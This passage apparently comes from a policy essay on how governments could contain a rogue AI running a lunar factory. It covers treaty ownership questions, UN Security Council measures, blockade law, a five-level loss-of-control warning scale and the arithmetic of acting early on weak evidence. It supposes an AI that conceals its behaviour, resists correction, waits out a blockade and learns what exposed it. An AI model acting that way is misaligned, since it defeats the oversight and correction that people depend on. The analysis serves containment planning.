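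A lunar factory could raise questions that the treaty's drafters did not foresee. Under Article VIII, objects that people land or build on the Moon keep the same owners. It is less clear who would own a robot that an AI had made from lunar soil, or which state would have jurisdiction over it. The state that registered the original factory would have the strongest claim, but it might prefer to deny any connection with the machines.

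The UN Security Council could provide the firmest legal basis. Under Article 41 of the UN Charter, it can order measures short of armed force, including the interruption of trade and of "radio, and other means of communication". That would cover refusing launches and closing ground stations, and probably jamming. The Council must first find a threat to peace, but the threat need not come from a state. In 2014 it found that the Ebola outbreak was such a threat. All UN members would have to obey the order, including those with launch industries, but any of the five permanent members could veto it, including the United States, China and Russia, the three countries that launched the most rockets in 2025.

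A state that refuses to launch cargo from its own territory is not conducting a blockade in the legal sense. Forcibly preventing another state from launching is far more serious, because blockade is traditionally an act of war. The UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes the blockade of a state's ports or coasts by another state's armed forces. The definition does not mention launch sites, but attacking one would normally break the UN Charter's ban on the use of force. Article 42 of the Charter lets the Security Council authorise a blockade if milder measures are inadequate.

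States acting without the Council could plead necessity, which can excuse an otherwise unlawful act if it is the only way to avert a grave and imminent danger. They would have to show that the danger was real and that the act did not seriously harm another state's essential interests. This would be hardest while the outpost was small and had not yet done any damage, which is also when a blockade could achieve the most.

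### Acting early on weak evidence

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a five-level scale of warning signs. At level 2, troubling behaviour appears only occasionally in systems that people are using. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, evidence of strategic concealment or measurable harm. At level 5, attempts to correct the AI no longer work and few ways to contain it remain. In the institute's *Q&A*, staff hope the scale will help policymakers judge when to pause and make a measured intervention before the risk grows.

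An outpost that waited quietly for supplies might never get past level 2 until it no longer needed Earth. This is the best reason to act early. Let p be the probability that a rogue AI controls the outpost, B the loss that acting now would prevent if it does, and C the cost of acting if it does not. Acting is worthwhile on average if

    p > C / (B + C)

Suppose B is $1 trillion. If a month's pause in launches and commands costs $1 billion, a probability of 0.1 per cent is enough to justify it. Destroying a fleet worth $100 billion would require a probability of about 9 per cent. Cheap, reversible measures therefore make sense on much weaker evidence than drastic ones, even though nobody could estimate B precisely.

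The main argument against acting early is that most alarms would be false. Suppose one satellite operator in 1,000 has lost control to an AI, and a test catches 99 per cent of such cases but wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other operators. Among 1,000 operators, the test would flag about 21, only one of which would have a rogue AI. Pausing all 21 for a month would still be worthwhile on the figures above, but the other 20 would suffer losses through no fault of their own. After a few such episodes, companies might hide malfunctions, and governments might ignore the next warning.

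States could also abuse a low standard of evidence. To delay a rival, a government could claim that a rogue AI was using the rival's satellites, and the rival could respond with a similar accusation. Early action might also teach a real rogue AI which behaviour had given it away, or persuade an undecided AI that it could not safely cooperate with people.

These objections are weaker against short, limited measures than against a full blockade. Governments could agree in advance that a specific warning sign would trigger an inspection and a brief pause in launches, and that they would compensate the operator if they found nothing. They could require stronger evidence before jamming a link, and an international decision before stopping another country's rockets. An automatic end date would reassure operators and rivals that the measure was temporary. But an outpost with five years of spare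 parts could wait out a six-month order, so governments would have to agree to renew it at least nine times before the parts ran out.
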